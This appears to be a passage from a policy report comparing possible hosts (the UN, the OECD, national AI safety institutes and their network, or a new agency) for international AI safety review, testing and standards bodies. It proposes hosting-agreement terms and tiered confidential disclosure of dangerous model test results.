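The record does not show that pressure to serve the host's own programme has changed a body's agenda. UNSCEAR resisted UNEP's proposal for closer links, and nobody has shown that UNSCEAR took up a subject as a result.

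The evidence that hosts influence agendas through documents and expert lists is only suggestive. GPAI is the strongest example, but governments changed its decision rules at the same time as OECD staff took over the drafting. At the UN panel, comparing the rejected candidates with the 40 members would help show whether the UN bodies that reviewed the candidates affected the agenda.

The hosts' missions may have affected which ministries sent delegates to the IPCC and Codex. The evidence for this is also only suggestive, because some governments later changed which ministries sent them while the hosts stayed the same.

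There is therefore much better evidence for administrative effects than for effects on scientific content. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference, since several of these bodies keep the host's employees away from the drafting or have experts and governments check it. But effects on content are also harder to detect. An auditor can count vacant posts and late reports, while an official who leaves a topic out of a first outline may leave no trace. No record has emerged in any of the eight cases of a host's staff altering a scientific conclusion, but few outsiders have had the access they would need to find one.

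Administrative problems can also change an agenda, because a body cannot report on a risk it had no staff to examine. So far these delays have not served the missions of the organisations involved, since the postponed subjects included wildlife at UNSCEAR and dioxins at Codex.

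## Where an AI safety assessment body could sit

In 2025 and 2026, politicians, researchers and AI companies proposed new international bodies for AI. Most of the proposals combine several jobs, and a host that suits one may be a poor choice for another. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and share the technology with countries and companies that follow its rules. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds.

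### Three tasks

The AI Safety Report and the UN panel both review published research. This requires good scientists, a small staff and the trust of the countries that will use the result. Reviewers do not need confidential information, so the host's relationship with AI companies matters little.

Testing models is much more demanding. Testers need engineers, computing power and access that companies do not give the public, such as access to a model with its safeguards switched off. They also need to keep secrets, because a successful test may produce a working cyberattack.

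Advising on standards means turning evidence into recommended tests, limits and reporting rules. Standards cost companies money and affect trade, so governments will want to negotiate them. Codex tries to keep its scientific experts apart from the negotiations over food standards, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

Having one body test models, review the evidence and recommend standards would save money and let the people who know the models best write about them. But the body would be judging its own tests when it reviewed the evidence, and once it had recommended a standard, it would have an interest in evidence that supported that standard.

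### The UN and the OECD

The ratings in the table are rough judgements based on the eight cases and on what each kind of host does now.

| Host | Speed | Technical staff | Access to developers | Legitimacy | Secure funding | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretariat | Quick with borrowed staff, slow to hire | Few | Weak | Widest, but the United States objects | Poor | Brief coverage so far |
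| UN specialised agency | Slow | Some, in its own field | Weak | Wide | Mixed | Depends on its mission |
| OECD | Moderate | Stronger on policy than testing | Some, through voluntary reporting | Moderate; China is not a member | Good | Low priority so far |
| National institute | Fast | Strong | Strong | Weak abroad | Good while ministers agree | Strong |
| Network of national institutes | Moderate | Strong but scattered | Through its members | Moderate; China is not a member | Depends on members | Moderate |
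| New organisation | Slow to found | Must recruit | Depends on its founders | Depends on who joins | Uncertain | Founders could write them into the mandate |

The oldest proposal is for an "IPCC for AI". Canada and France announced one in 2018, and it became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). A close copy of the IPCC would have a plenary that approved each summary line by line, making it harder for governments to disown the findings later. The IPCC's repeated failure to agree on a timetable suggests that such a body would also be slow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals modelled on the IPCC, the UN's civil aviation agency, the physics laboratory CERN and others, and reports that many scholars oppose copying any single institution.

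The UN panel has the same purpose as the IPCC but no plenary. Its supporters mainly stress legitimacy. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), diplomats and officials who met in New York that February described the UN as the only forum where every country has an equal seat. They also wanted clear rules on who writes and approves the panel's reports, and thought effective panels relied on a small core writing team.

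Some proposals would also give the UN a role in testing and standards. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the UN panel help develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a UN platform with powers to set standards and oversee their implementation. Countries would gradually take on binding obligations through international conventions.

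The United States is the main obstacle to testing AI models inside the UN Secretariat, because it voted against appointing the UN panel's members and most of the leading developers are American. For a review panel, funding is the bigger concern, since a hiring freeze helped leave half of UNSCEAR's posts empty. The UN panel avoided this problem by borrowing staff, but model testers would be harder to borrow because AI companies want to hire them too.

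A specialised agency such as the ITU or UNESCO has its own budget and staff, so a freeze at the Secretariat would not automatically apply to a body housed there. Brookings warns that dividing AI work among UN agencies could turn national bodies, companies and outside experts into bystanders. Both agencies also have their own AI programmes and might try to use an assessment to promote them, as UNEP apparently did with UNSCEAR.

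Governments could instead create a new UN agency. The leaders' appeal of September 2026 comes close to proposing one but leaves the institution's legal form open. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the text. An agency without the United States and China would have little chance of checking the most capable models.

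Brookings argues for placing the body at the OECD. It thinks the UN should use an existing organization with a good record instead of building a new one, and considers the merged GPAI diverse enough to be credible and small enough to work quickly. It also values the OECD's mix of regular dues and voluntary contributions. However, China is not an OECD member, and GPAI's topics moved towards the OECD's own after OECD staff took over the drafting.

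In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pouget and colleagues suggested dividing the review between two hosts. According to the summary in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the UN would build agreement among governments on broad policy questions, which might take longer. Another organisation, relying on academics, would assess extreme risks more often and pass its results to the UN.

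The two reports now divide the subject roughly this way, but the report on severe risks still has no permanent host institution. The division also means that a government that reads only the UN panel's report will find little on loss of control.

The OECD looks like the most practical international host for the report on severe risks, provided the chair keeps control of the report's scope and independent writers keep drafting it. China could still nominate an adviser, as it did while Britain was the host, though it might be less willing to take part in a report from an organisation of mostly American allies.

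### National institutes and their network

A national institute is the strongest candidate to do the testing. Britain's institute already tests models and works with the main developers, and Pouget and colleagues favoured leaving the review there too until a better host was ready. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the institute's remit changed twice in 15 months and that its narrower scope raises doubts about whose concerns it serves.

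This objection is more serious for a review that many countries are supposed to trust than for a single test, because whether a model completes a cyberattack doesn't depend on which government employs the tester. But a government's priorities still affect which tests its institute runs.

Several countries could share control by working through the network that links their AI safety institutes. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its *Mission Statement* (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety.

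In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government did not announce a separate staff or budget, so the network presumably depends on what each institute contributes. Members have met alongside large AI research conferences, in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026.

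The network's new name drops the word "safety", as the British institute's did ten months earlier. Britain may have influenced the change, but the network chose words about measurement rather than the institute's replacement, "security". Its ten members, which have different policies, may simply have found measurement easier to agree on.

The network's output so far is mostly advice on method. Its first guide, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises evaluators to define what they want to learn, keep settings and scoring comparable, work hard enough to bring out what the model can do, and keep proper logs. Evaluators who make little effort to bring out a dangerous ability can miss it. The members plan further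 guidance on AI agents.

They have also tested models together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The list of participants includes all ten members except the United States.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that the United States withdrew from joint testing and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". The criticism seems too strong for the network's work on methods. The US standards institute, NIST, published the members' agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the British institute still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. The criticism is more convincing for joint testing,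 the task for which the network would most need American help.

The network's membership is also narrow. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member and proposes an African institute that could test models and represent the continent's priorities. Adding such an institute would make the network more legitimate, but the institute would need access to expensive computing power to participate fully.

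The network may gain a larger role under the Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories recognised that the network could help make test methods and results comparable and available to more countries, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They included Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States.

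### A new organisation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with an agreement on AI chips and other measures. Together, these would give governments some assurance that others were developing advanced AI safely. AI experts also asked in 2025 for an independent body to oversee a list of international prohibitions, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The countries that accepted the prohibitions would set up the body.

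Industry leaders have made similar proposals with the United States in charge. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body that would vet advanced models before release and could slow the industry down. He would model it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. OpenAI supports a US-led body with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

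An American-led assessment body would probably get good access to American models. But the companies it assessed would have helped to design it, and China might not accept American leadership of an organisation that inspected Chinese models.

The founders of a new organisation could write severe risks into its mandate without having to fit in with a host's programme. The main problem is time, since IRENA and the panel on chemicals each took years to set up. Agreement may be even harder to reach on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the lack of consensus on AI's risks with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, governments are also likely to proceed in small steps.

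Money is the other difficulty. Brookings's minimum budget is $25 million to $35 million over five years, and a body that tested models would presumably need much more. Having no host institution would not remove outside influence either. IRENA, for example, came to depend heavily on its host country.

### Terms for a hosting agreement

If governments choose an existing host, they can limit its influence in writing. They could start with a clause like the one IPBES obtained in 2013, which makes the secretariat accountable only to IPBES on matters of substance. An AI body should specify what "substance" includes, such as the choice of subjects and experts, the wording of reports and the date of release. Somebody other than the host would then have to supervise the staff's work. IPBES has a plenary for this, but the AI Safety Report has only a chair, who could become too powerful if nobody else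 could hold the secretariat to account.

The clause would not settle who appoints the secretariat's head. UNEP filled the post at UNSCEAR over the objections of the Committee's bureau, so the agreement could require the host to get the body's consent, not just consult it. Governments might then block one another's candidates and leave the post empty. A deadline would help. If the body did not reject a candidate within, say, 30 days, the host could make the appointment.

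UNSCEAR's vacant posts and nearly empty trust fund also suggest protecting some posts and keeping a financial reserve. The host could promise not to freeze posts funded by contributions to the body, and the body could hold a year's spending in reserve. A body that spent $6 million a year would then have to leave $6 million unused, even while other work lacked funding. A UN host might also be unable to promise an exemption, because it does not control UN-wide freezes.

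A right to publish without the host's clearance is worth having, even though none of the eight cases includes a documented attempt by a host to stop a report. A host may own the copyright in a report, as the British government does with the AI Safety Report. The host would lose the chance to catch an embarrassing error, like the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers, but it could ask for a disclaimer, as the OECD had on GPAI's early reports. A testing body would need a narrower right that allows a check for dangerous details before release.

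The assessment body and its host would also need a procedure for disputes, since UNEP had none for handling UNSCEAR's complaints. An agreement could set a deadline for replies, name an outside mediator and keep disputed arrangements unchanged until the dispute is settled. This would take staff time and might turn small disagreements into formal ones. It could also delay an urgent appointment, so the mediator would need the power to allow temporary measures.

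The body should also be able to leave its host, without the short deadline that GPAI's members faced before the merger. It could review its host every five years and give 18 months' notice of a move, taking its money, archives and website with it. But a host that might lose the body would have less reason to invest in it, and staff might look for more secure jobs. Governments that disliked a report could also use the review to threaten the secretariat.

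These terms would be easiest to obtain before choosing a host, as IPBES's experience with UNEP suggests.

### A review panel and a testing body under separate hosts

Suppose the UN hosts a review panel and the network runs a joint testing body from one member's national institute. A developer gives the testers a new model before release. In 36 of 200 attempts, the model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in hospital software. The testers cannot publish the attack, but the panel is finishing its yearly report and needs to know how much weight to give the result.

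The testers could prepare three versions of their findings:

| Version | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Model, date, type of test, success rate and main uncertainties | Everyone |
| Restricted report | Design of the test, tools the model used, help it received and records of failed attempts | Three members of the panel, at the testers' premises |
| Full record | The attack and the exact instructions that produced it | The testers, the developer and the maker of the hospital software |

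Governments and companies have already agreed to part of this. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute also argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold dangerous data and techniques for getting round safeguards.

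The testers would enter each test in a register that the panel could see before starting it. If the host withheld an unwelcome result, the panel would notice that a registered test had no reported result. The developer would have ten working days to ask for trade secrets or dangerous details to be removed from the public summary, but could not have the success rate removed.

The panel's three readers would take no copies. They would send their colleagues a short signed statement on whether the public summary was fair and what limits the result had. For example, they might warn that the testers had told the model which program to attack. The panel would cite the summary and note that the summary rested partly on confidential evidence. If a second institute repeated the test and the model succeeded 44 times out of 200, the panel could report a success rate of about a fifth with more confidence.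 The testers would release more once the software's maker had fixed the flaw. A standards advisory body under a third host would receive the summary and the panel's assessment but not the restricted report.

Choosing the three readers would be difficult. Some members of the present UN panel work for AI companies and should not see a competitor's results. The testers' government might also refuse to admit members from rival countries. If only that government's allies could read the evidence, the panel would lose much of the legitimacy that justified placing it in the UN. The panel could choose from a longer list of members the government had approved, and publish the number it had turned down. If the panel could not accept anyone on the list, it could still cite the summary but say that none of its members had checked it.

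Developers could also refuse to take part. Those that signed the Paris declaration promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and neither Google nor Meta signed. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The panel would then know most about the developers that cooperated, and their models could look more dangerous than those of developers that refused. The panel could reduce this problem by listing the leading models that no independent body had tested.
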